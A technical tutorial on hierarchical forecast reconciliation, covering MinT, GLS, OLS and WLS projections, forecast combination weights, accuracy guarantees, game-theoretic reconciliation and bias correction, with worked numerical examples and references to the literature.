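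### Why the weights on the series do not matter

One might expect a better forecast of GDP to cost some accuracy elsewhere. To see why it does not, write any other admissible rule as G + D, where G is the MinT matrix. Both rules satisfy the constraint, so DS = 0. The covariance of the bottom-level errors under the other rule is

(G + D)W(G + D)' = GWG' + DWD' + GWD' + DWG'.

The last two terms are zero, because GWD' = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'D' and S'D' = (DS)' = 0. The other rule therefore adds DWD' to the bottom-level covariance and SDWD'S' to the covariance of all the series. The diagonal entries of SDWD'S' are variances and can't be negative, so any departure from MinT leaves the error variance of each series the same or larger.

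With W = diag(16, 4, 4), the error variances under four rules are:

| Rule | Total | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Total, move A and B equally | 16 | 6 | 6 | 28 |
| Bottom-up | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| OLS | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| MinT | 5.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 12 |

MinT has the lowest figure in every column, so no set of positive weights on the columns could favour another rule.

A common complaint about MinT is that decision-makers cannot use it to favour the levels that matter most to them. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, though they call MinT the state of the art for reconciling point forecasts (single numbers rather than distributions). If W is known, favouring a level during reconciliation gains nothing. The complaint has more force when W is a rough estimate, or earlier, when the forecaster fits the models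 behind the base forecasts. Nugteren and colleagues apply their own level weights when fitting those models.

### Why the least-variance forecast is the nearest point

Applying the MinT matrix G and then S to the forecasts ŷ gives ỹ = S(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W⁻¹ŷ, which is the nearest coherent point to ŷ when M = W⁻¹. The two methods give the same result even though MinT is a rule chosen for its average performance over many occasions and the projection finds one point on a single occasion.

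They agree because of what the incoherence reveals about the errors. The forecaster knows one combination of the errors in advance, U'e = −U'ŷ. The best linear prediction of the whole error vector from it is

WU(U'WU)⁻¹U'e = −WU(U'WU)⁻¹U'ŷ.

Adding this predicted error to the base forecasts gives the constraint formula with M⁻¹ = W. In the example with W = diag(16, 4, 4), Total accounts for 16 of the 24 units of variance in the incoherence, so its predicted error is 16/24 of −10, or −6.67. The predicted errors for A and B are 1.67 each. After the MinT correction, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the incoherence.

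When W is diagonal, the squared distance (y − ŷ)'W⁻¹(y − ŷ) divides each error by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance) and adds up the squares. A miss of 6.67 in Total is 1.67 standard deviations, and a miss of 1.67 in A or B is 0.83. The nearest coherent point is therefore the possible outcome that would require the least unusual set of errors.

### GLS and MinT give the same forecasts

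GLS uses Σ, the covariance of the gaps between forecasts and true means, while MinT uses W, the covariance of the gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Wickramasuriya and colleagues presented MinT as a new approach, but Wickramasuriya later proved that the two methods give the same reconciled forecasts.

The proof splits each forecast error into two parts:

y − ŷ = (y − Sβ) − (ŷ − Sβ) = S(b − β) − ε.

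The part S(b − β) is the chance movement of the outcome around its mean, and it is coherent. It is also uncorrelated with ε, because ε depends only on information available when the forecaster made the forecasts. If Ω is the covariance matrix of b − β, then

W = SΩS' + Σ.

The covariance matrix appears in the constraint formula only in its product with U. Since S'U = 0, the product SΩS'U is zero and WU = ΣU, so W and Σ give the same projection.

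Suppose, for instance, that Σ = diag(16, 4, 4) and that the outcomes of A and B vary around their means independently, each with a variance of 9. Then W is:

| W | Total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 13 |

Multiplying by U = (1, −1, −1)' gives (34 − 18, 9 − 13, 9 − 13) = (16, −4, −4), the same as with Σ, so the reconciled forecasts are again (93.33, 41.67, 51.67).

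This also shows how MinT avoids the identifiability problem. Forecasters can't calculate the coherence errors because they never observe β. But they can estimate W from past forecasts and outcomes, and W contains everything about Σ that the projection uses.

Wickramasuriya also shows that OLS, which uses equal weights, can be optimal even when W is not kI. If Σ = kI, then W = SΩS' + kI, and OLS is still optimal even though the forecast errors for Total can have a much larger variance than those for A and B. Wickramasuriya suggests that this may be realistic if the base forecasts stay close to the true means.

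### Simplified versions of W

A full W has many entries, and forecasters often replace it with something simpler. Suppose that in the running example the error variances are 16, 4 and 4, that the errors of Total have a covariance of 6 with those of A and 2 with those of B, and that the errors of A and B are uncorrelated. The usual choices then give:

| Method | Assumption about base forecast errors | Matrix used | Reconciled forecast |
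|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Uncorrelated, same variance in every series | diag(1, 1, 1) | (96.67, 43.33, 53.33) |
| WLS by number of components | Uncorrelated, variance proportional to the number of bottom-level series in the sum | diag(2, 1, 1) | (95, 42.5, 52.5) |
| WLS by variance | Uncorrelated, each series with its own variance | diag(16, 4, 4) | (93.33, 41.67, 51.67) |
| MinT | None beyond W itself | Full W | (90, 37.5, 52.5) |

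In weighted least squares (WLS), the matrix is diagonal but its entries can differ. Athanasopoulos announced two WLS estimators and software for them in a 2014 talk.

WLS by number of components sets the diagonal to the row sums of S. This follows if all bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and the error variance of each aggregate is the sum of the bottom-level variances below it. For a year split into half-years and quarters, the entries are 4 for the year, 2 for each half-year and 1 for each quarter. The method needs no record of past errors, so it suits forecasts based on managers' judgement. Its assumptions are not fully consistent, because if the error for Total were the sum of the errors for A and B, it would be correlated with both, and a diagonal matrix leaves out those correlations.

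Hyndman, Lee and Wang proposed WLS by variance in 2016 as a simplification of Σ rather than W. Wickramasuriya explains that they recommended the variances of one-step-ahead forecast errors because the variances of the coherence errors were hard to estimate. This substitution can change the reconciled forecasts. In the example where Σ = diag(16, 4, 4) and the diagonal of W is (34, 13, 13), using only the diagonal of W gives (94.33, 42.17, 52.17), while GLS and MinT give (93.33, 41.67, 51.67). The results differ because the chance movements of the outcomes cancel in WU only if W keeps its off-diagonal entries.

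In the last row of the table, MinT lowers A from 40 to 37.5, even though the base forecasts for A and B sum to less than the forecast for Total. The errors of A and Total have a correlation of 0.75, so an excess in the forecast for Total suggests that the forecast for A is too high as well. None of the diagonal matrices can produce this adjustment, because with one constraint and no covariances, A and B must move up when Total moves down.

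### Each reconciled forecast as a combination

In the earlier OLS calculation, each reconciled forecast was a weighted average of a direct and an indirect forecast, with weights of two-thirds and one-third. MinT also takes a weighted average, but its weights depend on the forecast errors.

Forecasters had a rule for combining forecasts long before MinT. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose weights that sum to one and minimise the variance of the combined error. For two forecasts with error variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the weight on the first is

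(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

Take W = diag(16, 4, 4) again. The direct forecast for A is 40, with an error variance of 4. The indirect forecast is Total minus B, or 50, with an error variance of 16 + 4 = 20. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the weights are 20/24 = 5/6 and 4/24 = 1/6. The combined forecast is 5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 50 = 41.67, the same value the projection gives.

For B, the direct forecast is 50 and the indirect forecast, Total minus A, is 60. The variances are the same as for A, so the combined forecast is 5/6 × 50 + 1/6 × 60 = 51.67, which again matches the projection. For Total, the direct forecast of 100 has a variance of 16 and the sum of the parts, 90, has a variance of 8. The weights are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and the combined forecast is 93.33. The three combined forecasts add up without being constrained to, because MinT minimises the variance of each series separately.

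With the covariances of 6 and 2 from the previous example, the weights for A become 1.25 on the direct forecast and −0.25 on the indirect one. The combined forecast is 1.25 × 40 − 0.25 × 50 = 37.5, which is lower than both original forecasts. A store manager may find a weighted average easier to accept than an oblique projection, but a negative weight removes much of that advantage.

### Larger hierarchies

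In a larger hierarchy, each bottom-level series has several indirect forecasts. Hollyman and co-authors made an early link between reconciliation and forecast combination in 2021. Their method splits the hierarchy into pieces, each made of one aggregate level and the bottom level, reconciles each piece, and averages the results. If the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated, reconciling a piece gives each bottom-level series a weighted average of its direct forecast and one indirect forecast.

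Li and colleagues identify three limits of this approach. It uses only indirect forecasts from aggregates that contain the series in question. It optimises the weights within each piece but then takes a simple average, which need not be the best combination overall. Its weighted-average form also depends on the errors being uncorrelated.

Their own framework begins by listing the possible forecasts of each bottom-level series. Suppose A is the sum of A1 and A2, B is the sum of B1 and B2, and the base forecasts are 100 for Total, 40 for A, 50 for B, and 18, 20, 24 and 30 for the four bottom-level series. Let the base forecast errors be uncorrelated, with variances of 16 for Total, 4 for A and B, and 1 for each bottom-level series. A1 then has four forecasts:

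| Forecast of A1 | Value | Error variance | Optimal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 itself | 18 | 1 | 0.810 |
| A − A2 | 20 | 5 | 0.155 |
| Total − A2 − B1 − B2 | 26 | 19 | 0.024 |
| Total − A2 − B | 30 | 21 | 0.012 |

The weights come from the Bates-Granger rule for several forecasts, which also accounts for the covariances among them. For example, the forecasts built from Total share the errors of Total and A2. The combined forecast is 18.64, the same as MinT's. Hollyman's method omits the last row because B does not contain A1.

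Infinitely many other forecasts of A1 are possible, since adding any multiple of an incoherence to a forecast of A1 gives another one. Li and colleagues list n − m + 1 forecasts, one direct plus one indirect for each aggregate, and prove that every other linear forecast of A1 that respects the constraints is a weighted combination of these. They also prove that the rules that combine such lists with weights summing to one for each series are exactly the rules that satisfy GS = I. The constraint in MinT is therefore equivalent to requiring that combination weights sum to one. OLS and WLS also fit this framework, with their simplified matrices in place of W.

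The weights for each bottom-level series can be chosen separately. Although the error for Total is the sum of the bottom-level errors, choosing the weights for A1 and B1 together so that their errors offset each other brings no improvement. Li and colleagues write down the joint problem, whose matrix contains the covariances between the candidate forecasts of different series, and prove that deleting those covariances leaves the optimal weights unchanged. The reason is the same one that makes Q irrelevant. The rule that minimises the error variance of each bottom-level series also minimises the error variance of every sum, so there is no trade-off between them.

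For the tourism data, separability replaces one problem with 76,608 weights by 304 problems with 252 weights each, which can be solved in parallel. This greatly reduces computation compared with the joint combination problem, but not compared with the constraint formula, which inverts a single matrix of size 251. Separability is useful in practice when a forecaster has to estimate W and wants to stabilise the weights directly, for example by pulling them towards a simple average. The combination form allows this because it has a separate set of weights for each series, while the constraint formula offers no obvious way to do it.

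## When the nearest coherent point is more accurate

Some users need forecasts that add up, regardless of the effect on accuracy. For example, a company's department budgets have to sum to its total budget. Others reconcile because they expect smaller errors. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, treat these as separate motives. MinT reduces the error on average if the forecaster knows W. But any projection reduces the error every time, even if the forecaster doesn't know W, as long as the error is measured in the distance used to project.

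### The distance-reducing theorem

The earlier proof that ỹ is the nearest coherent point showed that, for any coherent y, the squared distance from ŷ to y is the squared distance from ŷ to ỹ plus the squared distance from ỹ to y. The outcome is always coherent, so y can be the outcome:

**‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − ỹ‖² + ‖ỹ − y‖²,**

where ‖v‖² means v'Mv. The left side is the squared error of the base forecasts, and the last term is the squared error of the reconciled forecasts. Reconciliation therefore lowers the squared error by exactly the squared distance moved, wherever on the coherent subspace the outcome falls. The proof needs no statistical assumptions, so the base forecasts can be biased and their errors can have any distribution. Panagiotelis and colleagues stated this as a guarantee for every loss based on such a distance.

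If the base forecasts are again (100, 40, 50) and the outcome is (105, 50, 55), the base errors are 5, 10 and 5, and their squares sum to 150. The OLS forecasts (96.67, 43.33, 53.33) have errors of 8.33, 6.67 and 1.67, whose squares sum to 116.7. The difference of 33.3 is the squared distance between the base and OLS forecasts. If the outcome is (96, 42, 54) instead, the sum of squared errors falls from 36 to 2.7, again a drop of 33.3.

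The forecaster can calculate this drop before the outcome arrives. It equals (U'ŷ)'(U'M⁻¹U)⁻¹U'ŷ. With a single constraint, this is the squared incoherence divided by U'M⁻¹U, so the drop here is 100/3. The forecaster can't know in advance what share of the total squared error the drop will be. It was 22% for the first outcome and 93% for the second.

Enforcing more constraints lowers the squared error further. In the earlier gross domestic product (GDP) example, the income components fell short of the GDP forecast by 5 and the expenditure components exceeded it by 6. With equal weights, enforcing only the income constraint lowers the sum of squared errors by 25/3, or about 8.3, and enforcing both constraints lowers it by about 30.4. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* describes the general pattern by splitting the base forecast error with a series of orthogonal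 projections, similar to Cochran's theorem, a classical result on dividing a sum of squares into separate parts.

Principato and colleagues apply the theorem to conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past errors to build a region that should contain the outcome with a chosen probability. Projecting every past forecast cannot increase any past error, measured with the distance used for the projection, so the radius that covers, say, 90% of the errors cannot grow. Their proofs assume that errors are independent and have the same distribution, an assumption they acknowledge time series usually violate.

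### Errors measured in another distance

The theorem's guarantee does not apply when the distance used to project differs from the distance used to judge the forecasts. The table below gives the squared errors for the outcome (105, 50, 55). Its last column divides them by 16, 4 and 4 before adding them, as the distance for M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4) requires.

| Forecast | Total | A | B | Sum | Weighted sum |
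|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25 | 100 | 25 | 150 | 32.8 |
| OLS | 69.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 116.7 | 16.1 |
| M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4) | 136.1 | 69.4 | 11.1 | 216.7 | 28.6 |

The weighted projection reduces the weighted sum from 32.8 to 28.6, as it must, but raises the ordinary sum from 150 to 216.7. It moves Total down by 6.67 when Total is already too low, and the weighted distance gives that mistake little weight.

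OLS also makes the forecast of Total worse, raising its error from 5 to 8.33. The theorem covers only the sum over all the series, so it doesn't guarantee a better forecast of Total. Part of a hierarchy can also get worse on average. Wickramasuriya simulated a hierarchy with 36 bottom-level series, six groups and a total, fitting the forecasting models to 100 observations. When the errors had no negative correlations, OLS lowered the mean squared error of the whole hierarchy by 4.3% but raised that of the six groups by 6.3%.

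OLS also has the smallest weighted sum in the table, although a different projection gives the coherent point nearest the base forecasts in the weighted distance. The theorem compares each projection only with the base forecasts, so on a particular occasion another projection can be closer to the outcome by luck.

Nespoli and colleagues give a condition for when an adjustment helps. Write a = ỹ − ŷ for the adjustment and r = y − ỹ for the error that remains. The ordinary squared error falls by

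‖a‖² + 2a'r,

so reconciliation helps as long as a'r is at least −‖a‖²/2. For OLS, a is perpendicular to the plane and r lies in it, so a'r is always zero. For the weighted projection, a = (−6.67, 1.67, 1.67), and because r adds up, a'r is −5 times the remaining error in Total. The squared error then falls by

50 − 10 × (outcome of Total − 93.33).

This is positive if Total turns out below 98.33 and negative if above. At 105, it is −66.7, which is the increase in the table.

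### How much an oblique projection can lengthen an error

A projection P acts on the errors as it does on the forecasts, so y − ỹ = P(y − ŷ), as the derivation of MinT showed. The largest singular value of P is the greatest factor by which P can lengthen a vector. It is at least 1 because P leaves coherent vectors unchanged, and Wickramasuriya notes that it equals 1 only for the orthogonal projection, OLS.

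To see why, take an error v that is perpendicular to all the directions in which P moves points. Pv is v plus some move k in those directions. Since v and k are perpendicular,

‖Pv‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖k‖².

The projection lengthens v unless k is zero. If k were zero for every v perpendicular to the moves, the coherent subspace would contain all of those vectors, and P would be the orthogonal projection.

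For M⁻¹ = diag(16, 4, 4), P lengthens errors most in the direction (1, 2, 2), which it maps to (3, 1.5, 1.5). The squared length rises from 9 to 13.5, so the largest singular value of P is √1.5, or about 1.22, and this projection can raise the sum of squared errors by at most 50%. For the outcome (105, 50, 55), the increase was 44%.

Bottom-up forecasting can increase the error much more. Suppose the base forecast for Total is exactly right and the forecast for each of m parts is too low by 1. The squared errors of the base forecasts sum to m. Bottom-up replaces the correct total with one that is too low by m, so the sum becomes m² + m, which is m + 1 times as large. The sum triples with two parts and grows a hundredfold with 99.

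### Accuracy on average

Wickramasuriya and colleagues argued in 2019 that MinT forecasts are at least as good as the base forecasts, because their errors are never larger when measured by the distance W⁻¹ defines. Panagiotelis and colleagues pointed out that this holds only for a loss that depends on W, so the ordinary squared error can still rise on a particular occasion, as it did above. Wickramasuriya then proved a result about the average ordinary squared error of each series.

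If the base forecasts are unbiased and W is known, the expected squared error of every series is no larger under MinT than under OLS or with the base forecasts. Summed over all series, the expected squared error under MinT is at most that under OLS, which is at most that of the base forecasts.

The comparison between MinT and OLS follows from the earlier result that departing from the MinT matrix can only increase the error variances. The comparison between OLS and the base forecasts follows from the distance-reducing theorem, because a sum of squared errors that falls on every occasion also falls on average.

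Only the comparison between MinT and the base forecasts needs a new argument. The base error is e = a + r, the adjustment plus the remaining error. Under MinT, the adjustment is

a = WU(U'WU)⁻¹U'e,

which depends on the errors only through U'e. The remaining error r is uncorrelated with U'e, since their covariance is WU − WU(U'WU)⁻¹U'WU = 0. So a and r are uncorrelated, and for each series i

Var(eᵢ) = Var(aᵢ) + Var(rᵢ).

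This is Pythagoras's theorem again, with variances in place of squared distances, and it applies to each series separately. The variance of the adjustment can't be negative, so MinT never raises the error variance of any series.

OLS has no such property for individual series. Let W = diag(4, 16, 16), so that the forecast for Total is the most reliable of the three. The expected squared errors are:

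| Forecast | Total | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| OLS | 5.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 24 |
| MinT | 3.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 21.3 |

OLS makes the good forecast for Total worse by giving too much weight to the poor forecasts for A and B. MinT gives them less weight.

Reconciliation can reduce the expected error and still make the forecasts worse on many occasions. Suppose that W = diag(16, 4, 4) is correct and that the errors are normally distributed. MinT then halves the expected sum of squared errors, from 24 to 12, but the base forecasts still have the smaller sum about 24% of the time, when ‖a‖² + 2a'r is negative.

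These failures mostly happen when the incoherence is small and reconciliation can improve accuracy only slightly. When the incoherence is 10, as in the running example, the probability of a failure is about 1.5%. The outcome (105, 50, 55) would be very unlikely under this W, because the remaining error in Total is about five standard deviations. A forecaster who saw it should suspect that W is wrong.

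The average result also depends on the base forecasts being unbiased. If they are biased, the projection acts on their mean error, and an oblique projection can lengthen it.

### Reconciliation as a game

The proof for MinT assumes that W is known and the forecasts are unbiased, and both conditions are hard to ensure. In *Game-Theoretically Optimal Reconciliation of Contemporaneous Hierarchical Time Series Forecasts*, van Erven and Cugliari (2015) worked on electricity demand, where they thought estimating the error covariance for the current time step was infeasible. They therefore asked which coherent forecast is safest when nothing is known about the errors.

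They start from a loss, which is the sum of the squared errors with a positive weight for each series that reflects what errors in it cost. In the earlier notation, M is a diagonal matrix of these costs. The forecaster chooses a coherent forecast z, and then an opponent chooses any coherent outcome y. The forecaster pays the difference between the loss of z and the loss of the base forecasts:

‖y − z‖² − ‖y − ŷ‖².

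If the forecaster chooses the projection ỹ, Pythagoras's theorem makes this difference −‖ỹ − ŷ‖² whatever the opponent does, so the forecaster always gains. If the forecaster chooses some other z, the difference is

‖ỹ − z‖² − ‖ỹ − ŷ‖² + 2(y − ỹ)'M(ỹ − z).

The opponent can choose y = ỹ, which makes the last term zero and already leaves the forecaster worse off than with the projection. Moving y from ỹ in the direction ỹ − z makes the last term arbitrarily large. So if nothing limits the outcome, the projection is the only coherent forecast that never does worse than the base forecasts.

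This argument holds even when the forecasts are biased, so Van Erven and Cugliari are able to use LASSO, a regression method that biases its forecasts by shrinking its coefficients towards zero.

They also let the forecaster restrict the possible outcomes to prediction intervals. Suppose A will be within 2 of its forecast of 40, and B within 2 of its forecast of 50. With equal weights, the nearest coherent point in that range is (94, 42, 52), at a squared distance of 44 from the base forecasts. Pythagoras's equation becomes an inequality, so the sum of squared errors falls by at least 44, compared with 33.3 without the intervals. But this guarantee fails if the outcome lies outside the intervals. For example, if the outcome is (105, 50, 55), the sum of squared errors rises from 150 to 194.

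#### Weights from costs or from errors

Without intervals, the game has the same solution as GLS with M = Σ⁻¹, but the weights mean different things. GLS moves a series a lot when its forecasts are unreliable, whereas the game moves a series little when its errors are heavily penalized. A company that cares mostly about Total would penalize errors in Total heavily, so the game would hardly change that forecast, even if it had the worst record of the three.

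Van Erven and Cugliari accept this because they treat reconciliation as separate from sharing information between levels. The forecaster should share information first, while producing the base forecasts, for instance by using the regional forecasts as inputs to the model for the total. They warn against relying on the cost weights to share information. If W is known, MinT is better on average for every choice of cost weights, as the earlier result about Q shows, so the argument for the game depends on distrusting W.

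The weights on forecast errors can also be hard to choose. A forecasting competition in 2012 gave the total a weight equal to the number of regions, so that it counted as much as all the regions together. Van Erven and Cugliari object that errors in the total are already larger. If the regional errors are uncorrelated and add up to the error in the total, the total's error variance equals the sum of the regional error variances, so a weight of 1 or 2 may be enough.

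#### The experiments

In a simulation with two regions, van Erven and Cugliari compared their method, which they call GTOP, with OLS and bottom-up. They used prediction intervals estimated from the training data. When all the noise in the regions cancelled in the total, the median changes in loss relative to the base forecasts over 100 runs were:

| Weights (Total, A, B) | Bottom-up | OLS | GTOP |
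|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +94.9% | −29.9% | −29.9% |
| 10, 1, 1 | +996.2% | +79.6% | −44.8% |
| 20, 1, 20 | +184.0% | −23.5% | −16.2% |

OLS is safe when errors in every series have equal weight, but it raised the loss by 80% when errors in Total had ten times the weight. In the last row, OLS did better than GTOP, which is consistent with the theorem.

Van Erven and Cugliari also tested the methods on French electricity demand, divided into 17 tariffs. With equal weights, GTOP lowered the loss by 1.6%, bottom-up by 1.0% and OLS by 0.2%. With a weight of 17 on the total, the reductions were 2.5%, 1.7% and 0.4%. These results probably overstate GTOP's lead somewhat, because van Erven and Cugliari chose the width of its intervals to give the best results for the second set of weights. Wickramasuriya notes that GTOP generally has no closed formula and requires a numerical optimiser, which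 can be a problem for large hierarchies.

*Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) also uses a worst case, but treats the error covariance as the uncertain quantity. It minimises the average size of past errors under the worst covariance matrix in a specified set, and reports more accurate forecasts than existing methods on five real datasets. The method is a compromise between MinT, which relies on a single W, and the game, which uses no covariance matrix.

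### Losses that are not squared distances

Van Erven and Cugliari point out that their proof also works for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes the squared error. Each one takes a convex function and measures the gap between its value at the outcome and the tangent line drawn at the forecast. For positive quantities, one such loss for an outcome y and a forecast x is

y log(y/x) − y + x.

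The coherent point with the smallest loss from the base forecasts (100, 40, 50) is (94.87, 42.16, 52.70). The reconciled Total is the geometric mean of 100 and 90, and A and B keep their ratio of 4 to 5. Reconciliation reduces the loss by 0.26 for every possible positive outcome. For the outcome (105, 50, 55), the loss falls from 1.52 to 1.26. This map is not a projection in the sense used so far, because a geometric mean is not linear.

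Projection can increase absolute error even when it reduces squared error. If the outcome is (100, 40, 60), the base forecasts are wrong only about B, by 10. OLS spreads this error over all three series, leaving errors of 3.33, 3.33 and 6.67. The sum of squared errors falls from 100 to 66.7, but the sum of absolute errors rises from 10 to 13.3, and the average percentage error rises from 5.6% to 7.6%.

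No other reconciliation rule can avoid this problem. Suppose the outcome could be (90, 40, 50), (100, 50, 50) or (100, 40, 60). The base forecasts have a total absolute error of 10 for each outcome, or 30 across all three. Any coherent forecast has a total absolute error of at least 40 across all three, so it is worse than the base forecasts for at least one outcome.

Even on average, coherence and a low absolute error can conflict. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, and the means of the parts add up to the mean of the total. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median, and medians usually do not add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) illustrates this with two series that each follow a skewed distribution (a gamma distribution with mean 2). The best forecasts are:

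| Error to minimise | Each part | Sum of the parts | Total, parts uncorrelated | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| Percentage | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

For percentage error, the best forecast for the total is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for the parts when the parts are uncorrelated. Reconciling these forecasts must make at least one of them worse by that measure. The commentary concludes that only weighted sums of squared errors, or increasing functions of them, make sense for judging coherent forecasts. That is slightly too strict, since the mean also minimises every expected Bregman divergence. The commentary accepts absolute error when the distributions are symmetric, but notes that daily sales of one product in one shop are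 not symmetrically distributed.

The same commentary gives stock levels as an example. A shop that wants to meet demand 95% of the time needs a forecast of the 95th percentile of demand. It makes no sense to force these forecasts to add up across a group of shops, because the 95th percentile of total demand is almost always smaller than the sum of the shops' percentiles. The shops rarely all have unusually high demand on the same day.

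A user may also care more about the results of decisions than about any measure of error. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) notes that nearly all reconciliation work has aimed at accuracy, and considers the forecasts' value to the people who trade on them. The distance-reducing theorem applies to that value only if the value depends on the errors through the squared distance used in the projection.

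## Unbiasedness, and methods that give up the projection

MinT requires GS = I so that unbiased base forecasts stay unbiased. A forecaster who doubts that the base forecasts are unbiased has less reason to impose this condition, and several methods drop it.

### Which adjustments keep forecasts unbiased

Consider any linear rule whose results always add up. Its output must be S times some vector of bottom-level forecasts, so the rule has the form ỹ = SGŷ. If β is again the vector of means of the bottom-level outcomes, the outcomes of all the series have mean Sβ. Unbiased base forecasts have the same mean, so the reconciled forecasts have mean SGSβ. They are unbiased exactly when

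SGSβ = Sβ.

If SGS = S, this holds for every β. Conversely, if it holds for every β, then setting β = (1, 0) shows that SGS and S have the same first column, and setting β = (0, 1) shows that they have the same second column, so SGS = S. The same argument works for larger hierarchies, with one such vector for each column of S.

The equation SGS = S means that SG leaves the columns of S, and therefore every coherent point, unchanged. This makes SG, by definition, a projection onto the coherent subspace. Multiplying on the left by (S'S)⁻¹S' gives GS = I, the constraint in MinT. A linear rule therefore preserves unbiasedness for every β if and only if it is a projection.

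### Top-down forecasting

Top-down forecasting with equal shares gives A and B half of Total each, so both rows of G are (0.5, 0, 0). It changes (90, 40, 50), which already adds up, to (90, 45, 45). If the true means are 90, 40 and 50 and the base forecasts are unbiased, the new forecasts are on average 5 too high for A and 5 too low for B.

Any other fixed shares have the same problem. If the shares are p and 1 − p, GS has rows (p, p) and (1 − p, 1 − p), so it can't be the identity matrix. Applying the rule twice gives the same result as applying it once, so the rule is a projection in the algebraic sense, but only onto a line in the coherent plane. With equal shares, that line runs through (2, 1, 1).

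Taking the shares from forecasts leaves (90, 40, 50) unchanged, but this rule isn't linear and can still introduce bias. Suppose the true means are (100, 50, 50), the forecasts for Total and B are always 100 and 50, and the forecast for A is 40 or 60 with equal probability. All three forecasts are unbiased. Dividing 100 in proportion to the forecasts for A and B gives A either 44.4 or 54.5, which average 49.5 instead of 50.

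Top-down forecasting can give unbiased forecasts, although the literature often states that it never can. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) gives a counterexample in which A and B each equal 1 plus 0.8 times a common factor f, plus independent noise. The means of A and B are therefore always equal, so splitting an unbiased forecast for Total in half gives unbiased forecasts for both.

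The counterexample works because β cannot take every value. If β always lies in a smaller subspace spanned by the columns of some matrix K, unbiasedness requires only SGSK = SK. Nguyen and colleagues consider these restrictions plausible for series driven by a few common factors. But a forecaster who relies on such a restriction must know the right shares and expect them to stay fixed.

### Correcting the bias first

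Let δ be the vector of mean base forecast errors. After a projection, the mean reconciled error is SGδ. Suppose the forecast for Total is 10 too high on average and those for A and B are unbiased, so δ = (−10, 0, 0). OLS turns this into (−6.67, −3.33, −3.33). The bias in Total shrinks by a third, but the forecasts for A and B become biased.

A projection cannot remove a bias that satisfies the aggregation constraint. If δ = (−10, −5, −5), the forecasts for Total, A and B are too high by 10, 5 and 5 on average. Because 10 = 5 + 5, the bias causes no incoherence, and every projection leaves it unchanged.

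The obvious remedy is to estimate δ from past errors and add it to the base forecasts before projecting. The projection is still needed because the correction removes only the average incoherence, so the forecasts on any one occasion can still be incoherent. The order of the two steps doesn't matter if the correction is a constant and the projection is fixed, because SG(ŷ + δ) = SGŷ + SGδ. It can matter for other corrections, such as multiplying each forecast by its own factor.

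Estimating the bias also adds noise. If past errors are uncorrelated over time and have variance v, adding the mean of T past errors to the forecast raises its error variance by v/T. The correction lowers the expected squared error only if the squared bias exceeds v/T. With v = 16 and T = 20, the bias must be larger than about 0.9 in absolute value.

Panagiotelis and colleagues tested this approach on Australian tourism flows. They compared forecasts that were only corrected for bias, only reconciled, or corrected and then reconciled. The last group was the most accurate. According to Wickramasuriya, they also found that reconciliation can limit the damage when bias correction fails.

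### MinT as a regression on incoherence

A constant correction works when errors have the same mean on every occasion, but not when they depend on the forecasts, as when a sales office overestimates only in years when it forecasts high sales. Writing MinT as a regression helps show what it does with such errors.

The earlier derivation showed that MinT adds to the base forecasts the best linear prediction of their errors given the incoherence. Nguyen and colleagues show that the same is true of the version that forecasters compute from data. If they estimate W by averaging the products of past errors, MinT is exactly the result of three steps:

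1. Regress the past errors of each bottom-level series on the past incoherences, without an intercept.
2. Multiply the estimated coefficients by the current incoherence, and add the result to the bottom-level base forecasts.
3. Sum the corrected bottom-level forecasts to obtain the others.

With W = diag(16, 4, 4), the coefficient for A is 4/24, which gives the earlier adjustment of 1.67 for an incoherence of 10. When the incoherence is zero, the predicted error is zero and MinT leaves the forecasts unchanged, whatever the past errors were.

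This is reasonable if the incoherence contains all the useful information about the errors. Nguyen and colleagues call this assumption very strong, because it implies that nothing in the history of any series could have improved the base forecasts. In most studies each base forecast uses only the history of its own series, so the history of one series may well help predict the errors in another.

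### Regressing on the forecasts themselves

Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, drop both the assumption that the base forecasts are unbiased and the requirement that the reconciled forecasts be unbiased. They split the expected squared error into a variance and a squared bias. In the notation used here, the mean reconciled error is

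SGδ + (S − SGS)β.

The term SGδ is the bias carried over from the base forecasts, and (S − SGS)β is the bias the adjustment adds. MinT assumes that δ is zero and requires S − SGS to be zero. Without that requirement, the added bias can offset the carried-over bias, or the forecaster can accept some bias to lower the variance.

The empirical risk minimiser (ERM) fits the forecasting models to the first part of the data, forecasts a later part, and chooses the G with the smallest average squared error on that later part. The solution is a regression of each bottom-level series on all n base forecasts.

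Wickramasuriya studied the ideal version of this rule, in which the forecaster knows the true averages instead of estimating them. The method is called MinT-U, for unconstrained MinT. It minimises the expected squared error over every G, which gives

**G = E[bŷ'] (E[ŷŷ'])⁻¹,**

where b is the vector of bottom-level outcomes and E denotes an average over all occasions. This is the usual formula for regression coefficients.

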